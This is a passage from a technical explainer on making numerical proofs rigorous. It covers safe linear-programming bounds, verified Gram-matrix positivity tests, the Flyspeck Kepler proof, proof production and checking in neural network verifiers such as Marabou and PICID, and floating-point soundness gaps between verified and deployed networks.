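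Rounding adds little to an interval's width. Most of the excess comes from treating related quantities as if they were independent, as in the toy network earlier. In a long computation the excess multiplies. Suppose a program repeatedly replaces x with x − x/2, starting from the interval from 0 to 1. The true range halves at each step, but the computed interval becomes 1.5 times as wide. After 20 steps the true range is less than a millionth wide, and the computed interval is more than 3,000 wide. Extra digits don't help, because the same thing happens in exact arithmetic. *Certification of Bounds of Non-linear Functions* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2013) singles out this kind of correlation as a reason interval arithmetic struggles with inequalities involving functions such as sines.

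One remedy is to split the input range into smaller pieces and bound each separately, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables. With six variables, cutting each one's range into ten parts gives a million pieces.

Another remedy is to use derivatives. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, give the example g(x) = x − arctan x for x between 1 and 2. Plain interval arithmetic puts g between −0.11 and 1.22, so it can't prove that g is positive. They instead expand g around the midpoint y = 1.5:

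g(x) = g(y) + g′(y)(x − y) + ½g″(ξ)(x − y)²,

where ξ is some point between 1 and 2. Interval arithmetic shows that g(1.5) is between 0.517 and 0.518, that the slope there is at most 0.693, and that the second derivative is never larger than 0.5 in size. Since x is at most 0.5 from the midpoint, g differs from g(1.5) by at most 0.693 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.409. It therefore lies between 0.108 and 0.927, which proves that it is positive.

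For short computations, plain interval arithmetic may be good enough. In *Certified Roundoff Error Bounds Using Semidefinite Programming*, Magron, Constantinides and Donaldson (2016) bounded the rounding error of a program that evaluates a polynomial in six variables using 15 operations. In multiples of the unit roundoff, interval arithmetic gave a bound of 922, semidefinite programming 760, and a method based on derivatives 721. Interval arithmetic was eight times faster than semidefinite programming, which was 28 times faster than the derivative method.

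### Safe bounds for linear programs

Interval arithmetic works well as a final check on a solver's answer because the check is short even if the search was long. Neumaier and Shcherbina, who gave a 20-variable example on which several solvers failed, also showed how to get a rigorous bound from approximate multipliers.

Suppose the unknowns x satisfy Ax ≥ b, each xᵢ lies between known bounds lᵢ and uᵢ, and we want a lower bound on cᵀx. The solver returns approximate multipliers y, and we replace any negative ones with zero. Let r = c − Aᵀy be the residual. Then

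cᵀx = yᵀAx + rᵀx ≥ yᵀb + rᵀx ≥ yᵀb + Σ min(rᵢlᵢ, rᵢuᵢ).

The equality follows from the definition of r. The first inequality holds because y ≥ 0 and Ax ≥ b, and the second takes the worst value of each unknown within its bounds. The bound holds for any y ≥ 0, however inaccurate, although a poor y makes it weak. A program can evaluate the right-hand side in interval arithmetic and report the lower end of the result. To prove that the constraints have no solution, we set c = 0. If a solution existed, the right-hand side would then be at most 0, so a positive value proves that there is none.

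In the example of the unsafe states with 3x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0.34, the exact multipliers were 1/3 and 1. Rounding the first to 0.3333 turns 3x ≤ 1 into 0.9999x ≤ 0.3333. Adding −x ≤ −0.34 gives

−0.0001x ≤ −0.0067.

If x is at most 10, the left-hand side is at least −0.001, so the inequality can't hold and there are no unsafe states. But the inequality holds for any x of 67 or more. There are no unsafe states in that range either, but these multipliers can't prove it, so the proof needs the bound on x.

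The bound x ≤ 10 can also serve as an extra constraint. Adding 0.0001 times this inequality cancels the leftover term and gives the false statement 0 ≤ −0.0057. The three multipliers 0.3333, 1 and 0.0001 therefore form an exact certificate, even though the first is rounded. Taking the minimum over the box has the same effect for every unknown at once.

A residual of 10⁻⁸ barely weakens the bound if the unknown is at most 10, but it can weaken it by 0.01 if the unknown can reach a million. In *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer programming*, Neumaier and Shcherbina therefore require rigorous bounds "of reasonable size" on all unknowns to guarantee that the solver loses no solutions. Neural network problems often meet this condition, because the inputs usually have known limits and interval arithmetic can use them to bound each neuron. If some unknowns have no bounds, software can instead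 correct the multipliers until Aᵀy = c holds exactly, so that r is zero. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* describes such a method, which is faster than solving each linear program exactly.

Mixed-integer solvers also add cutting planes, and a rounding error in one of these can remove a feasible solution. *Numerically Safe Gomory Mixed-Integer Cuts* (2009) defines a procedure as safe if all the inequalities it generates hold for every feasible solution in exact arithmetic. A procedure can do this by rounding in the direction that weakens the inequality. For example, if x can't be negative, x/3 ≤ 1/7 can safely become 0.333x ≤ 0.143.

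Careful rounding does not protect against a wrong formula. In *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues found sign errors in two formulas published by Neumaier and Shcherbina. On a small investment problem whose true minimum is −18,000, the faulty version gave a "rigorous" lower bound of about −3,023, which is false because it is above the minimum. The corrected version gave −18,963. They noticed the errors only because their own software reached contradictory conclusions. They list more than 30 works that cite Neumaier and Shcherbina's paper and say that nobody had reported the mistake.

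### Testing a matrix with a rounded factorization

For a sum-of-squares certificate, the corresponding task is to show that a Gram matrix has no negative eigenvalue. A standard test is to attempt a Cholesky factorization, which writes a symmetric matrix M as RᵀR, where R has only zeros below the diagonal. If the factorization succeeds, M has no negative eigenvalue, because xᵀMx = |Rx|² ≥ 0 for every vector x. The algorithm takes a square root to compute each diagonal entry of R. If M has a negative eigenvalue, the algorithm fails because one of the numbers under the square root is zero or negative.

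With rounding, the computed R no longer reproduces M exactly, so the factorization may succeed even if M has a slightly negative eigenvalue. But the exact product RᵀR is still positive semidefinite, whatever numbers R contains. *Verification of Positive Definiteness* (Rump, 2006) proves a bound on the distance between M and this product. If the factorization succeeds, the smallest eigenvalue of M is therefore greater than −c, where the program can compute c in advance.

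We can therefore test M by subtracting c from every diagonal entry, which lowers every eigenvalue by c, and running an ordinary floating-point factorization on the result. If the factorization finishes, the eigenvalues of the reduced matrix are all greater than −c, so those of M are all positive.

For a matrix with s rows and unit roundoff u, Roux (2025), in *Numerical Computations and Proofs*, gives

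c = (s + 1)u / (1 − (s + 1)u) × (sum of the diagonal entries),

plus a minute term for numbers too small for the format. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and entries around 1, c is only about 10⁻¹⁰ in double precision.

A solver's s × s Gram matrix Q also gives slightly wrong coefficients. Let δ be the largest error. Peyrl and Parrilo spread the errors over the matrix entries, which gives a correction E such that Q + E reproduces the polynomial. No entry of E is larger than δ, so adding E can lower an eigenvalue by at most sδ. So it is enough to show that Q still has no negative eigenvalue after sδ is subtracted from each diagonal entry, and Rump's test can show this. The program has to recompute δ rigorously because the solver's own value contains rounding errors.

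In the earlier example x⁴ − x² + 1, the solver's matrix had −0.7500003 in the corners and 0.4999998 in the middle. These give an x² coefficient of −1.0000008, so δ is 8 × 10⁻⁷ and sδ is 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. The smallest eigenvalue is about 0.25, far larger than sδ, so the matrix passes the test. This shows that an exact certificate exists without writing one down. Henrion and colleagues point out that this avoids constructing large matrices of fractions.

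The test can't accept a claim with no margin, such as (x² − 1)² ≥ 0, whose only Gram matrix has zero eigenvalues. *Abstract Interpretation with Higher-Dimensional Ellipsoids and Conic Extrapolation* (2015) reports that standard libraries fail even on a matrix of zeros, which is positive semidefinite. If the claim has some margin, Roux recommends constraining the solver from the start to matrices whose eigenvalues are at least sδ. The solver's stopping threshold gives an estimate of δ, which isn't known before the solver runs.

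### False loop invariants and ValidSDP

Roux gives an example of the errors that such a test must catch. A program starts with two numbers x₁ and x₂ satisfying x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2.25. It then repeats two steps forever: it replaces x₁ with x₁x₂, then sets x₂ to −x₁. The task is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every pass through the loop preserves. A widely used solver, SDPT3, returned the condition p ≥ 0 with

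p = 1 + 2.46x₁² + 2.46x₂² − 2.46x₁²x₂² − 5 × 10⁻⁷(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴).

All of the solver's error measures were below 10⁻⁸, but the invariant is false. Starting from x₁ = x₂ = 1.06, three passes lead to roughly (−1.59, 1.59), where p is about −2.4. Roux also found that a published invariant for another program was false. For that program, the rigorous method proved a different invariant of degree 8.

Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, built the test into ValidSDP, a library for the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). An outside solver computes a candidate Gram matrix, and Coq runs the factorization itself. They also proved in Coq that the method is correct, including Rump's error bound, which would have exposed a sign error like the one in the linear programming formulas.

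ValidSDP was compared with several other tools, including NLCertify, which checks certificates in Coq using exact fractions. The table gives total times for five problems.

| Problem | Variables | Degree | ValidSDP | NLCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reaction | 3 | 2 | 4.1 s | 2.0 s |
| caprasse | 4 | 4 | 8.9 s | 2.6 s |
| magnetism | 7 | 2 | 4.7 s | 14.5 s |
| schwefel | 3 | 4 | 5.7 s | 56.1 s |
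| heart | 8 | 4 | 38.0 s | no proof |

ValidSDP solved 27 of the 42 problems, more than NLCertify, but NLCertify was faster on nine of the 14 that both tools solved. The largest problems ValidSDP solved included a polynomial of degree 12 in four variables, which took about eight minutes. The comparison is not entirely fair to NLCertify, which couldn't handle the form of some of the problems. At least three of the 42 claims were false, so no tool should have proved them.

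ValidSDP was also slowed by Coq, which couldn't use the processor's floating-point operations at the time. The library had to emulate them, which made each one about a thousand times slower. Coq gained access to hardware floating-point in 2019, and *Enabling Floating-Point Arithmetic in the Coq Proof Assistant* (Martin-Dorel, Melquiond and Roux, 2023) reports that this made ValidSDP at least ten times faster. If someone repeated the comparison today, exact fractions would probably lose most of their speed advantage on the smaller problems.

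### The Kepler conjecture

The largest test of these methods is the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18, or about 74 percent, of space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998, but the proof relied so heavily on computer calculations that the referees never fully certified it. Hales then started the Flyspeck project to check the whole proof with proof assistants.

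The argument reduces every possible counterexample to one of 18,762 graphs, then uses linear programs to show that none of them can occur. For about half the graphs, the first linear program was too weak, so the software split the problem into cases. This produced 43,078 linear programs.

The original constraints contain irrational numbers, which the project replaced with decimals that weaken each constraint. Hales and colleagues illustrate this with x − √2y ≤ π, x + y ≤ √35, x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 0. The first two become x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15 and x + y ≤ 6. An ordinary floating-point solver finds approximate multipliers, and a separate program adjusts them so that the unknowns cancel exactly. In the example, multipliers of 0.704, 1 and 1.705 for the first three constraints leave

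−0.001x + 0.00032y ≤ −0.3074.

Adding small multiples of the bounds x ≤ 10 and y ≥ 0 removes the leftover terms and gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.2974, the same repair as for the multiplier 0.3333. The proof assistant HOL Light then checked the results using whole numbers, after multiplying everything by a power of 10. Checking all the linear programs took about 15 hours on one computer, not counting the time to find the multipliers.

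The nonlinear inequalities took far longer. The project split the domains of several hundred inequalities, with up to six variables each, to create more than 23,000 inequalities on smaller domains. An untrusted search program chose the splits and the number of digits. HOL Light then proved each inequality with interval arithmetic and the derivative method from the x − arctan x example. This took about 5,000 processor-hours on 32 cores. A second run on different machines took about 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results.

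These calculations used rounded numbers, but HOL Light built its floating-point numbers from whole numbers and proved the result of every operation as a theorem. The project never used the processor's floating-point operations in a formal proof, which made the checking much slower than the original C++ code.

A few inequalities had no margin because the two sides were equal at one corner of the domain. For these, HOL Light proved equality at the corner in exact arithmetic. Near the corner, it showed that the derivatives have the signs that put the maximum at the corner, and farther away it used intervals to prove strict inequality. Exact arithmetic was therefore necessary at only one point of each domain.

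### Compilers, rounding modes and hardware

Rump says the matrix test is like a mathematical proof, provided that the hardware and software work as specified. The main requirement is that each basic operation satisfies the standard error bound. Rump's bound holds for any order of operations, so the test can use any ordinary library routine for the factorization.

A program that computes ab − ba should get exactly 0, but it may not if it holds the two products in different precisions. Some PCs can keep intermediate results to more digits than double precision, so the program might store the first product in double precision and keep the second in the longer format. Rump therefore assumes that the computer calculates and stores every result in the same precision.

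Interval arithmetic also usually depends on switching the processor's rounding direction. A program may compute the same sum twice, rounding down for the lower bound and up for the upper bound. A compiler that ignores the rounding direction can treat the second sum as a duplicate and reuse the first, which makes one of the bounds wrong. Rump shows that a program can avoid switching by rounding each sum or difference to the nearest floating-point number as usual, then widening the result in both directions by slightly more than the largest possible rounding error.

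Using hardware arithmetic inside a proof assistant adds the processor to the trusted base. Martin-Dorel explains in *Hardware floating-point computations in Coq* that when Coq began to use the processor's whole-number arithmetic in 2006, it relied on an unstated assumption that the processor would always agree with Coq's definitions. In 2013, Coq's developers replaced this with explicit axioms for a new type of machine integer, so that users could see what they were assuming. A proof that uses hardware floating-point numbers also depends on the processor matching Coq's description of them. Flyspeck avoided this assumption but took 5,000 processor-hours, which few engineers could spend each time they changed a controller.

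## What does a separate proof checker add?

With a separate proof checker, users don't have to trust the solver. The solver can be large, fast and sometimes wrong, because the checker rejects its bad proofs, so a solver error leaves the user with no proof instead of a false one. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives two conditions for this to work: the checker must be much simpler than the solver, and there must be a strong guarantee that the checker's own code is correct.

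### Proofs from SAT and mixed-integer solvers

A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or q". If no choice works, the solver can prove it by recording the clauses it derived. For example, "p or q" and "p or not q" together imply p. If the list also contains "not p", the result is a contradiction. In LRAT, a common format for such proofs, each step lists the earlier clauses it relies on, so a checker never has to search for them.

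Proofs from SAT solvers contain no rounded numbers, and each step is quick to check, but a proof can have so many steps that checking them all takes a long time. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to settle a question about Pythagorean triples, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes.

SAT methods apply directly to binarized neural networks, in which every neuron is either on or off. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver and a checker that handle the constraints of such networks without translating them into clauses. They produced fully checked answers for 99 percent of the paper's robustness questions, compared with 62 percent for the best earlier method, and the certified solver was nine times faster.

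VIPR is a format for the results of mixed-integer solvers, in which each line of a proof is an inequality with a reason. When the solver has split a problem, as in the earlier example with 1/3 ≤ x ≤ 2/3, the proof refutes each case and then adds a line that combines the refutations. The exact mode of SCIP 10.0 can write its log in this format. The checker recomputes each line in fractions and solves no linear programs, so its running time depends on the length of the log and the size of the fractions.

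### Marabou's proof trees

The neural network verifier Marabou splits a problem into cases by whether each ReLU unit is on or off, then refutes each case with linear arithmetic. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced a way to record this search as a proof.

The toy network from the first section is small enough to show the whole proof. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, its one unit computes z = max(0, x), and its output is y = z − x/2. The claim is that y never reaches 0.6, so the verifier looks for a solution with y ≥ 0.6. It also introduces an unknown a = z − x, which is never negative and is zero when the unit is on. This gives two equations,

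z − x/2 − y = 0 and z − x − a = 0,

along with a lower and an upper bound for each unknown.

If the unit is off, then z = 0 and x ≤ 0. The left side of the first equation is at most 0 + 1/2 − 0.6 = −0.1, so it can't equal 0. If the unit is on, then a = 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

x/2 + a − y = 0,

and here too the left side is at most 1/2 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.1. Neither case contains a solution, so the claim is true.

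The proof is a tree with one split and two leaves. Each leaf holds a certificate with one multiplier per equation: (1, 0) for the first leaf and (1, −1) for the second. The checker adds up the multiplied equations, uses the bounds to find the largest possible value of the left side, and accepts the leaf if that value is negative.

This is a variant of Farkas' lemma in which the unknowns don't have to cancel, because their bounds limit whatever is left over. As with Neumaier and Shcherbina's safe bounds, slightly wrong multipliers can still prove the leaf, as long as the checker computes the sum correctly.

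The number of leaves can double with every unit, so Marabou also looks for bounds that show whether a unit is on or off without a split, and records each one as a bound-tightening lemma. In the toy network, the first equation gives z = y + x/2, which is at least 0.6 − 1/2 = 0.1. Since z is positive, the unit must be on, so a = 0. With this lemma, the vector (1, −1) refutes the whole problem without a split.

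A lemma's proof has two parts. A vector of multipliers shows that z ≥ 0.1, and a rule about ReLU units then gives a = 0. The vector alone is not enough, because the second step depends on the bend in the ReLU function.

### The first checker

Marabou's first checker is a C++ program that goes through the tree, confirms the splits and tests each vector. Testing a vector takes little time, even with fractions. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

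But this checker computes in floating point. In the 2022 tests, it correctly rejected 77 leaves because their vectors didn't lead to a contradiction, probably as a result of numerical instability in Marabou. More worryingly, if the exact sum is zero or slightly positive but the computed sum is negative, the checker would accept a leaf that may contain a violation. There was also no proof that the C++ code was free of ordinary bugs.

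### A checker with a proof of its own code

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic, so they could run the checker and prove it correct in the same language.

Their soundness theorem covers a query, which consists of the equations, the bounds on the unknowns and the ReLU constraints. If the checker accepts a proof tree for a query, the query has no solution. The argument follows the shape of the tree:

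- At a leaf, a valid vector rules out any solution. This uses only the easy half of Farkas' lemma. The harder half, that a suitable vector always exists, affects whether Marabou can find a proof but not whether an accepted proof is correct.
- At a split, every solution of the original query lies in at least one of the two cases. The checker also confirms that the split concerns a ReLU unit that is really in the query. Without this test, a faulty tree could split on a unit that doesn't exist and leave some solutions out of both cases.

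The theorem has two important gaps. The first is that the query includes bounds on the hidden units, which Marabou calculates before the proof begins by passing the input bounds through the network. If Marabou rounds one of these bounds in the wrong direction, the checker may accept a correct proof about the wrong constraints. Zombori and colleagues' trick could therefore still work despite exact checking if the mistake happened at this stage.

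The second gap is that Desmartin and colleagues programmed the rules for the bound-tightening lemmas in Imandra but had not yet proved that the rules are sound. They switched the lemmas off for their tests, which limits the method to problems that Marabou can solve without them.

The tests used a collision-avoidance network with 137 ReLU units and a robot controller with 32. Marabou produced 506 proofs, and the researchers checked the 456 that were smaller than 5 megabytes. Both checkers accepted all 456. The table gives average times.

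| Network | Marabou's search | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

In these tests, checking a proof in Imandra took almost five times as long as finding it. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this mainly to exact arithmetic and to their use of lists, which are easier to reason about than faster data structures. Much of the slowdown may therefore be avoidable. The two checkers never disagreed, so the tests didn't include a case where exact checking caught a mistake.

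### Removing unnecessary lemmas

Marabou has to record lemmas before it is clear which ones the final argument will use, so its proofs contain many unused lemmas. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* describes two ways to remove them.

The first method traces dependencies. When Marabou closes a leaf, the method identifies which bounds the vector uses and keeps only the lemmas that establish those bounds. It then does the same for the proofs of those lemmas.

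The second way uses up spare margin. Suppose the left side at some leaf is at most −2, and without a certain lemma it would be at most −1. The leaf is still impossible without the lemma, so the lemma can be removed. The remaining proof has a smaller margin, which doesn't affect an exact checker but leaves a floating-point checker less room for error. The experiments used Marabou's floating-point checker.

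The best version made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent. It added 7 to 20 percent to verification time. The table gives averages for a version that minimizes each vector separately. Proof size is the number of vectors, counting both leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Size before | Size after | Check before | Check after |
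|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 7.8 s |
| Neural certificates for control | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 2.6 s |
| Digit classifier (CORA) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
| Max-pooling network | 55,343 | 34,852 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |

The digit classifier has 1,750 ReLU units and took by far the longest to check, although its proofs had fewer vectors than the others. Each vector in a larger network covers more equations, so the number of vectors is only a rough guide to how long checking takes.

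Smaller proofs also let Marabou finish more problems. In a test on 180 ACAS Xu queries, with 16 gigabytes of memory, the original version ran out of memory 57 times and proved 82 claims. A version that removed unused lemmas while running never ran out of memory and proved 107 claims, though it reached the five-hour time limit on 29 queries.

### Proofs in a standard format

Marabou's proofs originally had their own format, so only purpose-built programs could check them. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli et al., 2025) describes a verifier that writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers. Carcara, an existing program, can check these proofs in exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is much smaller than the verifier and was written independently of it. Other software can translate Alethe proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which has a small kernel.

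PICID divides the work between Marabou and a SAT solver. The SAT solver chooses which units to switch on or off, and Marabou tests whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. The final proof combines the SAT solver's LRAT steps with Marabou's vectors.

The proofs also speed up the search. Suppose the SAT solver has switched on units 3, 7 and 12, and Marabou finds a contradiction whose vector uses only the bounds for units 3 and 12. Then no violation can have both of those units on, whether or not unit 7 is on. The SAT solver records this as a new clause and skips all such cases. PICID proved claims 2.3 to 5 times faster on average than a version of Marabou that also wrote Alethe proofs.

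The table shows what happened to PICID's "safe" verdicts when it ran on 16 processor cores.

| Benchmark | ReLU units | "Safe" verdicts | Complete proof accepted | Proof with gaps or errors | Check ran out of time or memory | No proof written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 110 | 98 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Control certificates | 64–198 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 128 | 263 | 216 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
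| Digit classifiers | 512–1,024 | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Isac and colleagues report that more than 99 percent of the proofs were valid. That figure leaves out checks that didn't finish and verdicts that had no proof. Of all 598 "safe" verdicts, 527, or 88 percent, came with a complete proof that Carcara accepted.

The 54 verdicts without a proof came from preprocessing, the simplification that Marabou performs before the main search. Marabou's proofs don't cover this stage. A user who wanted every verdict checked would have to rerun those queries with less preprocessing.

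Checking could also take longer than solving. For ACAS Xu, PICID took an average of 618 seconds to reach a "safe" verdict, while Carcara, which used only one core, took 1,014 seconds to check the proof. Isac and colleagues suspect that the 16 parallel searches often proved the same facts separately, which made the combined proof longer than necessary.

### True claims with broken proofs

Before PICID writes a vector into a proof, it tests whether the vector leads to a contradiction. If the test fails, PICID leaves a marked gap in the proof. This may happen because the claim is true but the vector was too inaccurate, or because there is a real violation.

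Both verifiers had numerical trouble with the control certificates, and PICID wrongly reported "safe" for one query on which Marabou had found a violation. The gaps in PICID's proof showed which cases could contain the error, and anyone who required a complete proof would have rejected the verdict. Carcara also found errors in the proofs of two other control certificates. Only PICID had called those "safe", so it is unknown whether those verdicts are correct.

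A broken proof still narrows the remaining work, because the checker identifies the leaves that failed. Each is a linear program with many on-or-off choices already made, so an exact solver may handle it even if solving the whole problem exactly would be too slow. Isac and colleagues designed the gaps to let users pass those cases to a more numerically stable solver. If that solver finds valid multipliers, the proof is complete. If it finds that the linear constraints do have a solution, the case needs another split or contains a genuine violation.

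A checker can also catch errors unrelated to rounding. The wrong formula for average pooling in auto_LiRPA produced false bounds, and a verifier that had to derive each bound from the network's equations couldn't have justified them. But if the same mistake had been in the program that wrote the equations, a checker would have accepted the result.

### Proofs for faster verifiers

The verifiers that win competitions handle larger networks than PICID, partly because they use faster methods whose steps are harder to turn into detailed proofs. On ACAS Xu, for example, NeuralSAT reached 135 "safe" verdicts in an average of 76 seconds, compared with PICID's 110 in 618 seconds. But only 58 of NeuralSAT's verdicts had a checked proof, compared with 98 of PICID's. NeuralSAT's checker took an average of 2,816 seconds and relies on a mixed-integer solver that computes in floating point, so those 58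 proofs are weaker evidence than PICID's.

*TorchLean* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check the layer-by-layer bounds that the leading tools compute. An outside program supplies bounds for each step of the network's computation. The checker goes through the same steps in Lean and accepts the bounds only if they agree with its own calculation or pass the required tests. It doesn't matter whether the outside program ran on a graphics card or rounded carelessly. *TorchLean* also uses the same definition of the network to run and verify it, which avoids translation errors.

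For simple interval bounds, this kind of check repeats the original calculation in a slower system. It saves work only when the outside program has done something harder, such as searching for a good set of bounds.

Another approach is to prove the claim for a smaller network. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) divide the proof into two parts. One shows that the smaller network is safe, and the other shows that its possible outputs include every output of the original, so the original is also safe.

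The smaller network comes from merging neurons with similar ranges. In one example, three neurons feed into the output with weights 1, 1 and −5. For the inputs in question, the first two are always 0 and the third lies between 0.09 and 0.11. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45, so the smaller network replaces all three by adding that interval to the output. A checker only has to confirm the interval and the remaining weights.

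If the interval is too wide, the smaller network may appear unsafe even though the original is safe. The method then restores some detail and repeats the verification. Elboher and colleagues had not yet implemented or tested the method, so it is unclear how much shorter the proofs would be for realistic networks.

### Verifying the certifier itself

A certification method that is simple enough needs no separate certificate, because its whole program can be verified. Tobler and colleagues verified the program for the method that bounds how fast a network's outputs can change.

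The replacement for the faulty certifier described earlier needs an upper limit on the factor by which each layer's weight matrix M can stretch its input. The faulty certifier estimated this factor from below, but the replacement approaches it from above. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than this factor but can be much larger. To get a closer limit, the program computes MᵀM, whose stretching factor is the square of M's, and takes the square root of its Frobenius norm.

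For example, let M have 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that its true factor is 2. The first estimate is the Frobenius norm of M, which is √5, or about 2.236. MᵀM has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so its Frobenius norm is √17, and taking the square root of that norm gives an estimate of about 2.031. Repeating the step gives about 2.001. The estimates get closer to 2 but never fall below it, so it is safe to stop at any point.

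The program uses exact fractions, which would grow longer with every multiplication, so after each round it cuts the numbers to 16 decimal places and adds a proven bound on the resulting error. Tobler and colleagues wrote the program in Dafny, a language that checks code against its specification, and proved that the program never approves an output if a small enough change to the input could alter it.

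They tested it on three image classifiers trained to have small stretching factors. The table shows the percentage of test images for which each certifier approved the network's answer.

| Dataset | Hidden neurons | Verified certifier | Unverified certifier | Time to compute bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,024 | 95.74% | 95.76% | 17 minutes |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 1,664 | 83.65% | 83.70% | 20 minutes |
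| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,536 | 46.12% | 46.42% | 19 hours |

The verified program therefore performed almost as well as the unverified one. On the digits, attacks on the network showed that at most about 97.5 percent of the answers could be robust, so the certifier's result was also close to the best possible. The long calculation happens once per network. Certifying an answer then takes about 8 milliseconds, because the program only compares the scores with the stored bounds.

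This approach suits only some safety claims. The certifier can show that small changes to an image won't alter its label, but it can't check a rule such as one forbidding ACAS Xu from advising "clear of conflict" in a given situation. It also works only for fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input), and is useful only if they were trained with this kind of certification in mind. The colour-photograph network classified 57.7 percent of images correctly, about 30 percentage points below the most advanced networks trained for this type of robustness. The proof also takes a few standard mathematical facts as axioms, including the inequality between the stretching factor and the Frobenius norm.

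Verifying a general-purpose verifier is much harder. Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. A recent verifier, Rocq-NN-Roll, has a complete correctness proof in the proof assistant Rocq and can handle a broader range of claims, but Isac and colleagues note that it works only for networks with a few neurons.

Tobler and colleagues' proof also assumes that the network computes its outputs with real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds them.

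## Does a correct proof about the model hold for the program that runs?

Most proofs about neural networks, like Tobler and colleagues', assume that the network computes with real numbers. The deployed program rounds its results, so it can violate a claim that is true of this ideal network. Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the rounding error arises in the program. Someone has to either prove a limit on how far the program's output can differ from the ideal network's or prove the claim about the program directly.

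### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two meanings of "sound". A verifier has theoretical soundness if its bounds always contain the exact output of the ideal network, even though the verifier itself rounds. It has practical soundness if its bounds contain every output that the deployed program can produce, including outputs that vary from run to run. They prove that interval arithmetic and its variants can have theoretical soundness without practical soundness.

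The order of addition can change a floating-point result. Suppose a neuron adds 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in double precision. The exact total is 2⁵³ + 2, but adding a single 1 to 2⁵³ leaves it unchanged. The table, based on an example in Szász (2026), *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, shows the sums for two orders.

| Order | Program's result | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
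| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

Interval arithmetic gives bounds that contain the exact total of 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 in any order of addition, but those bounds can miss the program's result. In double precision, a verifier that adds the two 1s first concludes that the result can only be 2⁵³ + 2, while a program that starts from 2⁵³ and adds each 1 in turn gets 2⁵³. If the next step subtracts 2⁵³, the neuron is 2 in the proof and 0 in the program. A difference in precision can cause the same kind of disagreement. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision.

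Interval bounds hold for the program that runs if the verifier adds in the same order and precision as the program. Rounding down never gives a larger result than rounding to nearest, and a larger exact sum never rounds to a smaller number. The program's running total therefore stays between the verifier's lower and upper bounds at every step. This argument fails if the verifier and the program add in different orders, because their running totals are then sums of different numbers.

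There are too many possible orders of addition to try them all. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) defines an order as a sequence of steps, each of which replaces two of the remaining numbers with their rounded sum. Three numbers allow three groupings, and ten allow more than 34 million. A neuron whose input is a small image of a handwritten digit adds 784 numbers.

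Szász and colleagues exploited these differences to build networks that are safe in the environment the verifier assumes but unsafe in the one where they run. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Unlike in Zombori and colleagues' experiment, where the verifier was wrong even about the ideal network, here the verifier can be right about the ideal network while the deployed one is unsafe.

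In slides from February 2026, Szász described two newer verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for the order of operations. According to the slides, they are the only verifiers that can bound the errors in these networks, and the work was being prepared for publication. The slides include no measurements, so it is unclear how tight the bounds are or how large a network the verifiers can handle.

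### Counterexamples to an exact certifier

Jia and Rinard had already found rounding errors that broke the certificates of a complete verifier, whose bounds leave no room to spare. Tobler and colleagues' certifier is more cautious. It requires the winning class to lead by more than Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant and ε the size of the allowed change. Since L is usually an overestimate, most approved outputs have some room to spare, which might protect them from rounding errors.

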